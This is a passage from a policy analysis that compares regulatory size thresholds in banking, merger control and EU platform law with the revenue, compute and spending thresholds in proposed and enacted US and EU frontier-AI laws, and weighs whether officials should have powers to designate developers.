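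Michael Barr, who oversaw the 2023 review, wanted stronger regulation, and Bowman wants to update the thresholds, so both had policies to defend. But on Davis Polk's own reading, the inspector general agreed with the Federal Reserve about the years when SVB was between the old threshold and the new one. The finding most relevant to AI is that the higher threshold left a fast-growing company under light supervision while its problems were building, and officials knew too little about it when it crossed the new threshold.

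The Federal Reserve adds to the delay by averaging a bank's assets over four quarters. A bank with assets of $70 billion, $90 billion, $110 billion and $130 billion in successive quarters averages $100 billion, so it reaches the $100 billion threshold when its assets are already 30 percent above it. Banks then get time to prepare for each requirement. SVB's first stress test would have come more than two years after it qualified. Such delays do little harm when a bank grows by 5 percent a year, but SVB tripled in size in two years, and Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in one. A preparation period for AI developers would therefore have to be much shorter, closer to 90 days than to two years.

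### WhatsApp and the price of a deal

Merger authorities use size thresholds to decide which deals companies must report before completing them. They review deals in advance because a completed merger is hard to undo. In one case, the American government needed 17 years and seven trips to the Supreme Court to undo El Paso Natural Gas's purchase of its only potential rival in a market.

The European Union bases its merger thresholds on turnover, the European term for revenue. Under the main test, the European Commission reviews a merger if the companies have a combined worldwide turnover above €5 billion and at least two of them each have EU turnover above €250 million. An alternative test uses lower figures, including EU turnover above €100 million for each of at least two companies.

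Facebook agreed to buy the messaging service WhatsApp for $19 billion in February 2014. WhatsApp had about 450 million monthly users, but its worldwide revenue in 2013 was only about $10 million, roughly 3 percent of the €250 million it would have needed in the EU alone to meet the EU's merger review threshold. The European Commission reviewed the deal only because three member states could have examined it under their own laws and Facebook asked for a single EU review instead.

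The turnover test missed one of the largest technology deals of its time, Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp, but the case doesn't show that the test let through a harmful merger, because the Commission reviewed the purchase anyway and approved it without conditions. In 2017 the Commission fined Facebook €110 million for giving misleading information during that review about whether it could match WhatsApp accounts with Facebook accounts.

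Germany and Austria responded in 2017 by adding tests based on the price of a deal. Companies must report a merger worth more than €400 million in Germany, or €200 million in Austria, even if the company being bought has very low sales. Facebook paid more than 30 times the German threshold for WhatsApp. The company being bought must also have substantial activity in the country, and the merging companies must meet some turnover conditions, which a large buyer usually satisfies.

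A price test works for young companies because a buyer pays for what it expects the business to become. It is harder to decide whether a company with almost no sales has substantial activity in a country. Joint guidance from the German and Austrian authorities allows other measures of activity, such as the number of local users. In 2021 an Austrian court fined Facebook €9.6 million for buying Giphy, a library of animated images, without reporting the deal as the new rules required.

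The EU itself tried discretion instead of a new threshold. In 2021 the Commission began encouraging member states to refer mergers to it even when those states had no power to review them. It used this approach to examine the gene-sequencing company Illumina's purchase of Grail, an American developer of cancer tests with no European revenue. The Commission blocked the deal in 2022, but in 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had lacked the power to accept the referral. The court reasoned that companies need to be able to tell in advance whether they must report a deal.

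Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp is the closest precedent for AI laboratories without revenue, such as Safe Superintelligence, whose $32 billion valuation would meet a threshold based on price. But a merger price is set on one date, and a developer's status under an AI law has to last. The total a developer has raised from investors might be a better equivalent to the merger price than its valuation, because the money raised is recorded in the company's accounts. A threshold of $1 billion raised over three years, combined with the compute test, would cover a well-funded laboratory before it sold anything.

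### What followed when the United States exempted more mergers

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger in the United States must notify the federal authorities and wait up to 30 days. In 2001 an amendment raised the main reporting threshold from about $15 million to $50 million. The authorities could still challenge any merger that harmed competition, whether or not the companies had to report it.

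*Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) used this change to measure the effect of merger reporting. It compared deals that the amendment exempted with larger deals that companies still had to report. Within each group, it also compared mergers between competitors, which are more likely to raise prices, with other mergers. If companies were responding to the exemption, the number of deals should rise mainly among exempt mergers between competitors, whereas a strong economy should increase all four kinds of deal.

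After the amendment, notifications fell by about 70 percent, and investigations of the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero, while mergers between competitors in that group rose sharply. Wollmann's *Online Appendix to "Stealth Consolidation"* (2018) estimates that the change led to 324 more mergers between competitors each year. Over ten years, the companies bought in those extra deals had combined revenue of about $53 billion. The appendix gives a much larger figure, $407 billion, for all exempt mergers between competitors from 1994 to 2011, but this includes deals small enough to be exempt before the amendment.

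In *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*, Wollmann found that companies also became more secretive. By 2011, when his data end, mergers with undisclosed prices had increased by nearly 50 percent relative to mergers with published prices. Lawyers had been warning clients that announcing an exempt deal could draw the authorities' attention to it. Research summarized in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (2021) suggests that firms can also structure mergers to fall below the threshold, although the act forbids this.

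These results don't prove that the extra mergers were harmful. Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, accepts that the threshold affected how many mergers took place but raises three objections to concluding more than that. Wollmann treated companies as competitors if they had the same four-digit industry code, which is usually much broader than a real market. His data also couldn't separate harmful mergers from useful ones, as he had acknowledged himself. And the authorities blocked so few mergers, an average of 13 a year before the change and 9 after it, that the data probably can't show whether the amendment reduced the number blocked.

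Wollmann's later study, *How to Get Away with Merger*, answers some of these objections for one industry. It examines about 4,000 ownership changes among American kidney dialysis centers between 1996 and 2017. Patients need treatment several times a week and go to a center nearby, so it is fairly clear which centers compete. Only about half of the purchases were large enough to report. When a reportable purchase would have left a town with very little competition, the Federal Trade Commission made the buyer sell centers in almost 90 percent of cases. It almost never did so for exempt purchases, even when one company ended up owning every center in the area.

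Medicare, the public health insurer, mostly sets the price of dialysis, so centers compete on quality of care. After purchases that were exempt from merger reporting and greatly reduced local competition, patients' survival rate fell 2 percentage points from 86 percent, and the share hospitalized rose 4 points from 64 percent. Wollmann estimates that requiring companies to report every dialysis merger would have produced about $2.1 billion in benefits and cost the government about $10 million. The $10 million excludes companies' reporting costs, which he argues a short form for small deals would keep low.

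The size of a dialysis merger was a poor guide to how much it would harm competition. Two centers worth $3 million to $5 million each can be the only ones in a town, so a merger between them would end competition there. An AI developer's revenue is a similarly poor guide to the danger the developer poses.

Exemption also mattered even though exempt mergers could still be illegal, because the authorities rarely learned about them in time. California could likewise learn too late about a danger at a developer that doesn't have to send it risk summaries. The merger evidence can't show how large this effect would be for AI. American authorities had more than 3,000 mergers a year to watch in Wollmann's data, whereas a state could follow a dozen or so frontier developers through the press, though it could miss models they use only internally.

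### The Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act (2022) imposes special rules on "gatekeepers", companies that control an important route between businesses and their customers. A gatekeeper may not, for example, rank its own products above a competitor's in search results. The act combines several measures of size, and the Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets all three conditions:

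- It had at least €7.5 billion in EU turnover in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one, and it offers the same platform service in at least three member states.
- That service, such as an app store, a browser or a search engine, had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.
- The service reached those user numbers in each of the last three financial years.

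The choice between turnover and market value has already made a difference. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, argued that it had low turnover in the EU and that its high market value came mainly from China. The EU's General Court rejected this argument in July 2024 and upheld the company's designation as a gatekeeper. The case also shows that a valuation threshold can work for a privately owned company like ByteDance, which has no public share price. ByteDance was an easier case because every estimate put its value far above the €75 billion threshold. A company valued at €70 billion by one investor and €80 billion by another would be much harder to classify. Safe Superintelligence would be well below the threshold.

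A company that meets the conditions can still try to show that a service isn't an important gateway. Apple did this for its messaging service, iMessage, and in February 2024, after a five-month investigation, the Commission decided not to apply the rules to it. Other Apple services, including the App Store, remained covered. The Commission can also designate a service that falls below the user thresholds. In April 2024 it designated iPadOS, the operating system of Apple's tablets, which had slightly too few end users but 11 times the required number of business users.

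Legislators can accept a less accurate threshold because these two powers let the Commission correct mistakes in both directions. AI laws could copy the procedure, but a rebuttal would be harder to judge. The Commission could study how businesses used iMessage, whereas tests can't easily show that a model lacks dangerous abilities.

The three-year condition would also suit AI badly, because a dangerous model could cause harm in its first year. A chatbot that passed 45 million users in its first year would not meet the condition until the end of its third. The delay makes sense for the act's own purpose, since the harm from a gatekeeper builds up slowly and the act aims at companies whose position is likely to last, not at services that are popular for one year.

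### Counting users under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, also from 2022, has a single threshold for its strictest rules. An online platform or search engine counts as "very large" if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10 percent of the population. The figure is a six-month average, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Very large services must assess and reduce risks to society, such as the spread of illegal products and harm to children, and pay for an outside audit every year. A service with enough users cannot avoid these rules through a rebuttal like the one for iMessage.

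The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* announced on 31 August 2026 that the Commission had designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, because it answers users' questions partly by searching the web. Stricter duties will apply to ChatGPT from January 2027. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* reports that OpenAI had counted about 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function, more than three times the threshold of 45 million. The games platform Roblox, designated on the same day, had reported 46.6 million users. If that figure was 4 percent too high, Roblox was actually below the threshold.

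This designation covers a service, not the training of models. If OpenAI developed a more powerful model and kept it inside the company, ChatGPT's user numbers would stay the same. The Digital Services Act deals with a widely used product, so it complements the state AI laws, which deal with the company that builds the model behind it.

Companies have disputed how to count users, most prominently in a case that the online fashion retailer Zalando brought against the Commission. Zalando sells its own stock and also lets other sellers offer goods on its site, but only the sales by others make it an online platform under the act. About 83 million people used the site each month. Zalando estimated that about 30 million counted, based on the other sellers' share of its sales by value.

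The General Court ruled for the Commission in September 2025. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal against the designation* (2025) explains that the threshold counts people who see other sellers' information, whether or not they buy anything. When Zalando and another seller offered the same product, they shared one page, and customers learned who was selling it only after choosing details such as the size. Zalando could not tell which visitors had seen the other sellers' information, so the Commission could assume that all 83 million had.

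Zalando told Euronews (2025) that without a common method of counting users, the law would apply unevenly. Zalando appealed in November 2025, and Brandstätter (2025) reported that the company would call the definition of a user "severely flawed". Amazon and the companies behind two pornography sites have also challenged their designations, according to A&L Goodbody (2025).

The court's approach would help with a threshold based on AI revenue. A law could count all $720 million in sales for the office-software company described earlier, unless the company kept records that justified a lower figure. This rule would settle most disputes quickly and give companies a reason to keep good records, but it would also cover some businesses that sell very little AI.

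### How close each measure is to the harm

A bank's assets and a platform's user count measure potential harm more directly than an AI developer's revenue, which shows only how much customers paid. A bank with $200 billion in assets can cause larger losses when it fails than one with $2 billion. The General Court emphasized in the Zalando case that a marketplace with 45 million users can expose all of them to a dangerous product.

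Even a good measure of size misses some risks. Silicon Valley Bank's assets put it among the larger American banks, but they didn't show that its depositors were unusually likely to withdraw their money all at once. In AI regulation, the compute threshold supplies some of the missing information about risk, so regulators don't have to rely on revenue alone.

Banking law can also regulate small banks lightly because the United States has a routine for handling their failures. The federal deposit insurer usually closes a failed small bank over a weekend and protects its insured depositors, and other banks continue to operate normally. No comparable arrangement exists for a small AI laboratory that loses control of a dangerous model. The argument that small companies do only small damage is therefore much weaker in AI than in banking.

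The American merger threshold rises each year with national income and has reached $134 million, but the bank thresholds are fixed. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, BPI urge Fed to modernize regulatory tailoring thresholds* (2026) reports that two trade groups asked the Federal Reserve in June 2026 to index them automatically. Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026) reports that Bowman said in October the Federal Reserve would consider adjusting them every five years for inflation and economic growth.

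| Regime | Measure and level | Indexation | Discretion | Known failure or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bank supervision | Assets of $250 billion; lighter standards from $100 billion | None; five-yearly updates under consideration | The Federal Reserve may apply standards between $100 billion and $250 billion | SVB grew quickly under light supervision |
| EU merger control | Turnover of €5 billion combined and €250 million each for two companies, or a lower alternative | None | The Commission may take referrals from states that can review the deal | WhatsApp fell below the thresholds |
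| German and Austrian price tests | Deal worth more than €400 million or €200 million | None | Authorities judge whether local activity is substantial | Local activity is hard to measure without sales |
| US merger notification | Deal worth $134 million | Yearly, with national income | Authorities may challenge any deal, but rarely hear of exempt ones | Exempt dialysis mergers reduced the quality of care |
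| Digital Markets Act | €7.5 billion in turnover or €75 billion in market value, plus 45 million users and 10,000 business users | None for the euro amounts | Companies may rebut; the Commission may designate below the thresholds | The three-year condition is slow for new services |
| Digital Services Act | 45 million monthly users | Changes if the EU's population shifts by 5 percent or more | Little; the Commission may end a designation after a year below the threshold | Companies and the Commission disagree about who counts as a user |

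## Revising the threshold and adding powers to designate developers

Only the legislature can change SB 53's $500 million threshold. The act does not adjust the figure for inflation, and no official can apply the heavier duties to a specific developer below it. Other laws and bills assign these decisions differently.

| Method | Who decides | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| New statute | Legislature | SB 53's original figure | Slow, and depends on political attention |
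| Automatic indexation | Nobody, once the legislature has chosen a formula | Inflation adjustment in Anthropic's 2026 framework | Corrects only for what the formula measures |
| Agency rulemaking | An agency, within statutory limits | FRONTIER Act | Lobbying and lawsuits over each change |
| Advisory report | Legislature, on an agency's advice | SB 53 | The legislature can ignore it |
| Designation | An agency, case by case | EU AI Act | Companies can't be sure of their status |

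Indexing the threshold to inflation is the most predictable way to revise it, but this solves only a small problem. A laboratory with no revenue would still fall below the threshold.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would combine rulemaking and legislation. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of the systems the bill covers, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. A joint resolution must pass both chambers and normally needs the president's signature, so this is about as hard as passing an ordinary bill. The main advantage is that Congress would have a specific text to vote on.

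### California's annual review

An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General use regulations to change which developers it covered. Legislators removed that power in the September 2025 amendments and gave the Department of Technology an advisory role instead. The department's first annual report on the act's definitions is due by 1 January 2027. As of early December 2026, the department does not appear to have published a report, draft or public consultation, so its view of the revenue threshold is unknown.

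The Attorney General's power would probably have done little to help the state cover a well-funded laboratory without sales, because the office couldn't have extended the law to smaller companies on its own.

An advisory report can also take a long time to have an effect. Suppose a laboratory with no revenue starts a training run of 5 × 10^26 operations in March 2027. The department could recommend covering such laboratories in its report of 1 January 2028. If the governor signed a bill that September and it took effect the following January, as happened with SB 53, the laboratory would take on the heavier duties in January 2029, 22 months after the run began. The legislature could act sooner, since it doesn't have to wait for a report. It raised SB 53's revenue threshold within two months, but it was already debating that bill.

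The law firm Orrick, in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), warns that the thresholds may not keep pace with AI training techniques. Reason Foundation questions whether the department can persuade the legislature to act. Orrick expects growing investment to bring more developers above the compute threshold, which is a reason to raise it. Reason Foundation is more concerned that efficient new models will stay below the threshold while older, less efficient ones exceed it. It cites a doubling of algorithmic efficiency every 16 months. At that rate, the compute needed for a given capability would fall from 10^26 to 10^25 operations in about 53 months, roughly twice as long as at the threefold yearly rate assumed earlier.

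Committee staff at the California Legislature describe the department's usual job as approving and overseeing the state's information technology projects, so it will probably need outside help to judge the risks of frontier models. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will also send legislators yearly summaries of safety incidents, and the Attorney General will send them yearly summaries of whistleblower reports. But developers below the revenue threshold don't send risk assessments to the state, so the department will have the least information about the companies whose lighter treatment it has to review.

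In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a long report on carrying out SB 53. The report lists which companies the law should cover among the early choices that will shape California's approach for years. Its summary proposes no new revenue figure, but it says California will need to respond to the possibility of AI fully automating AI research. Revenue would be a particularly poor guide to such research, which could happen entirely inside a laboratory.

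### The European Union's powers to amend and designate

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission both of the powers that California's officials lack. The Commission can raise or lower the threshold of 10^25 operations through a delegated act, a kind of regulation that it adopts under authority from the EU's legislators. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, then has three months to object and can extend that period by another three. The AI Act mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to change the threshold.

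The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria in Annex XIII of the act. These cover the model's number of parameters, its training data and compute, the kinds of input and output it handles, its benchmark results, and how many businesses and individuals use it. The Commission could designate even a model as small as DeepSeek-V2 if its developer offered it in Europe and its abilities matched those of the best models.

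A panel of independent scientists can prompt a designation by sending the Commission a "qualified alert". The panel may send one if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The Commission makes the final decision. A provider can ask it to reconsider after six months, but must give new and detailed reasons.

Under Annex XIII, the Commission designates a model based on what it can do and how many people use it, not on the developer's revenue, funding or research budget. This avoids the main fault of a revenue test, but the EU's duties would probably not apply to a model that a developer uses only for its own research, because they generally begin when a company puts a model on the market.

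As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have amended the compute threshold or designated a model below it, and no alert from the scientific panel appears to be public. Nobody yet knows how quickly the Commission could designate an AI model or how courts would rule on its decision. It has used similar powers over online platforms many times, and several of the companies affected have sued.

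### How the 2026 proposals would change coverage

The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill from June 2026, would have relied on revenue even more than the state laws do. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft added a revenue threshold to the definition of a frontier developer, which in the state laws depends only on compute. An online commentary, *Congress moves at tech pace*, calls this the "Ilya loophole", after Safe Superintelligence's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, because a laboratory with ample capital but no revenue could have trained frontier models without any obligations to the government.

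The FRONTIER Act, introduced the following month, closed that gap by removing revenue from its lowest tier and adding AI spending to the higher ones. It also gives a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, power to change the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, though the text before the U.S. House of Representatives allows only increases. The Under Secretary must review the thresholds at least every two years, decide whether an increase is warranted and publish the reasons.

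This one-way power fits poorly with the bill's standard. The Under Secretary is supposed to set each threshold so that the law covers the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and no others, taking into account inflation, training costs and advances in efficiency. Inflation is a reason to raise the dollar figures, but better algorithms are a reason to lower the compute figure, which the bill wouldn't allow. On a literal reading, only Congress could reverse an earlier increase, even if it turned out to be a mistake.

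The Under Secretary could only raise the FRONTIER Act's thresholds, and new thresholds would take effect no sooner than 180 days after the final regulation. Such a delay normally gives newly covered companies time to prepare, but raising the thresholds would not cover any new companies, so the delay would only keep some companies under the rules for another six months.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposed in August 2026 to drop revenue as a criterion. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes covering any developer that has trained or started training a model with at least 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. The regulator would review the compute threshold on a fixed cycle and adjust it as compute became a worse guide to capability. In time, the regulator would replace compute with a definition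 based on capability, with technical help from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, so legislators would have to reconsider the thresholds at least once.

At today's prices, ARI's spending test would exclude very few developers that meet its compute test, but like the $100 million test in SB 1047, it would exclude more as computing got cheaper. The test would also miss a developer that trained a frontier model two years ago and has spent little on training since, even if it still sells or uses that model.

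Anthropic's June 2026 framework keeps the revenue threshold but adds research spending as an alternative. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year, with advice from industry, academia and civil society. It might later add a capability threshold, since dangerous models may come to need less training compute. The framework calls for procedural, judicial and structural safeguards against "overbroad discretion", but doesn't specify whether the agency could change the criteria itself or would have to ask Congress.

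| Proposal | Test of company size | Who could change coverage |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Over 36 months, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Under Secretary of Commerce, but only by raising thresholds |
| ARI | At least $100 million spent on training in the past year | The regulator, for the compute threshold and a later capability definition |
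| Anthropic's framework | More than $500 million a year in AI revenue, or more than $1 billion a year in AI research spending | Unclear; an agency would review the criteria every year |

All three would cover a laboratory that had $60 million in annual revenue, spent $1.5 billion a year on AI research and trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. None of their coverage provisions would let an official designate a company by name if it did not meet the general test.

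### The dispute over Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had quietly shown lawmakers a draft federal bill. A company spokesperson told Reuters that the draft represented the proposals in the June framework, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, then confirmed in a written statement that the company had turned the framework into legislative language and shared it with a small number of congressional offices. Zvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes the statement.

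David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked the draft the next day in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He objected to its compute threshold of 10^25 operations. He accepted that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but predicted that the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his argument on 30 November that the threshold is about 100 times below the level of the leading models, and that compliance costs could give well-funded laboratories an advantage over smaller ones.

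Whether he is right depends on the bill's other test. The June framework would exempt a developer above 10^25 operations unless it also met the revenue or spending test, but it is less certain that the bill would. The law firm Baker Botts, in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), attributes the revenue and spending figures to the framework, not the bill's text.

If the bill includes those figures, Sacks's warning is mostly wrong about start-ups. Many start-ups could afford a run of 10^25 operations, which costs about $14 million at the price used earlier, but few earn $500 million from AI. The rules could still reach more established software companies over time, as AI accounted for more of their sales and large training runs became cheaper. If the bill has only the compute test, his warning is much stronger, because a company could become subject to federal duties by spending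 about $14 million on one model, and less as computing got cheaper.

A lower compute threshold also lets the law cover developers that build capable models efficiently, such as the low-cost chatbot company described earlier, a benefit that Sacks's comparison leaves out. A company-size test would still exempt most start-ups.

### What discretion would add and what it would cost

A power to designate developers would be most useful for regulating a laboratory like Safe Superintelligence if it crossed the compute threshold before it had substantial sales. An agency could look at the laboratory's funding, computing capacity and internal use of its models, and apply the heavier duties within months. With so few frontier developers, officials could study each borderline case properly.

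Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a regulator may struggle to keep the criteria for covering AI models up to date. Lobbying would make this harder. A company facing designation would lobby the agency not to designate it, while its competitors would have a reason to lobby for designation. Either side could then go to court. A statutory figure also attracts lobbying, as SB 53's history shows, but mostly before it becomes law.

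Some critics of strong regulators worry more about political abuse. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI found that the FRONTIER Act grants very strong rulemaking powers while Anthropic's draft bill grants almost none, and he considered Anthropic's bill weaker partly for this reason. But in comments that Zvi quotes in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he added that someone who takes safety seriously might still limit such powers, because a president who disliked a particular AI company could easily misuse them.

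Recent events make that concern realistic. According to CNA, the Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026 and in June forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. ARI writes that the administration regularly prevents frontier model releases using unspecified criteria. Anthropic therefore has a direct interest in limiting officials' discretion, though that doesn't make its argument wrong.

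The danger is much smaller if officials can only decide which developers must write frameworks and report risks. A developer that an agency wrongly designated under a law like SB 53 might spend a few million dollars on compliance, but it could keep training and selling its models. A wrongful suspension could cost it far more within days. Designation would be riskier in Illinois, where large developers must admit an outside auditor, and riskier still under a law that let officials block models.

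A legislature could make designation more predictable by limiting it to developers that have crossed the compute threshold. The statute could list the grounds, such as having raised more than $1 billion or using a frontier model extensively for internal research, and require the agency to publish its reasons. The developer could have 30 days to respond, 90 days to prepare and a right to appeal, and the designation could lapse after two years unless the agency renewed it. On that schedule, the laboratory that started its training run in March 2027 could be subject to the heavier duties by that autumn, more than a year earlier than through California's advisory process.

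Officials would need to designate developers less often if the general test covered more of them. Adding research spending as an alternative to revenue would automatically cover most rich laboratories that have no sales. Designation would then matter mainly for a developer that built a powerful model on a small budget, and the agency would first have to find out that the model existed.
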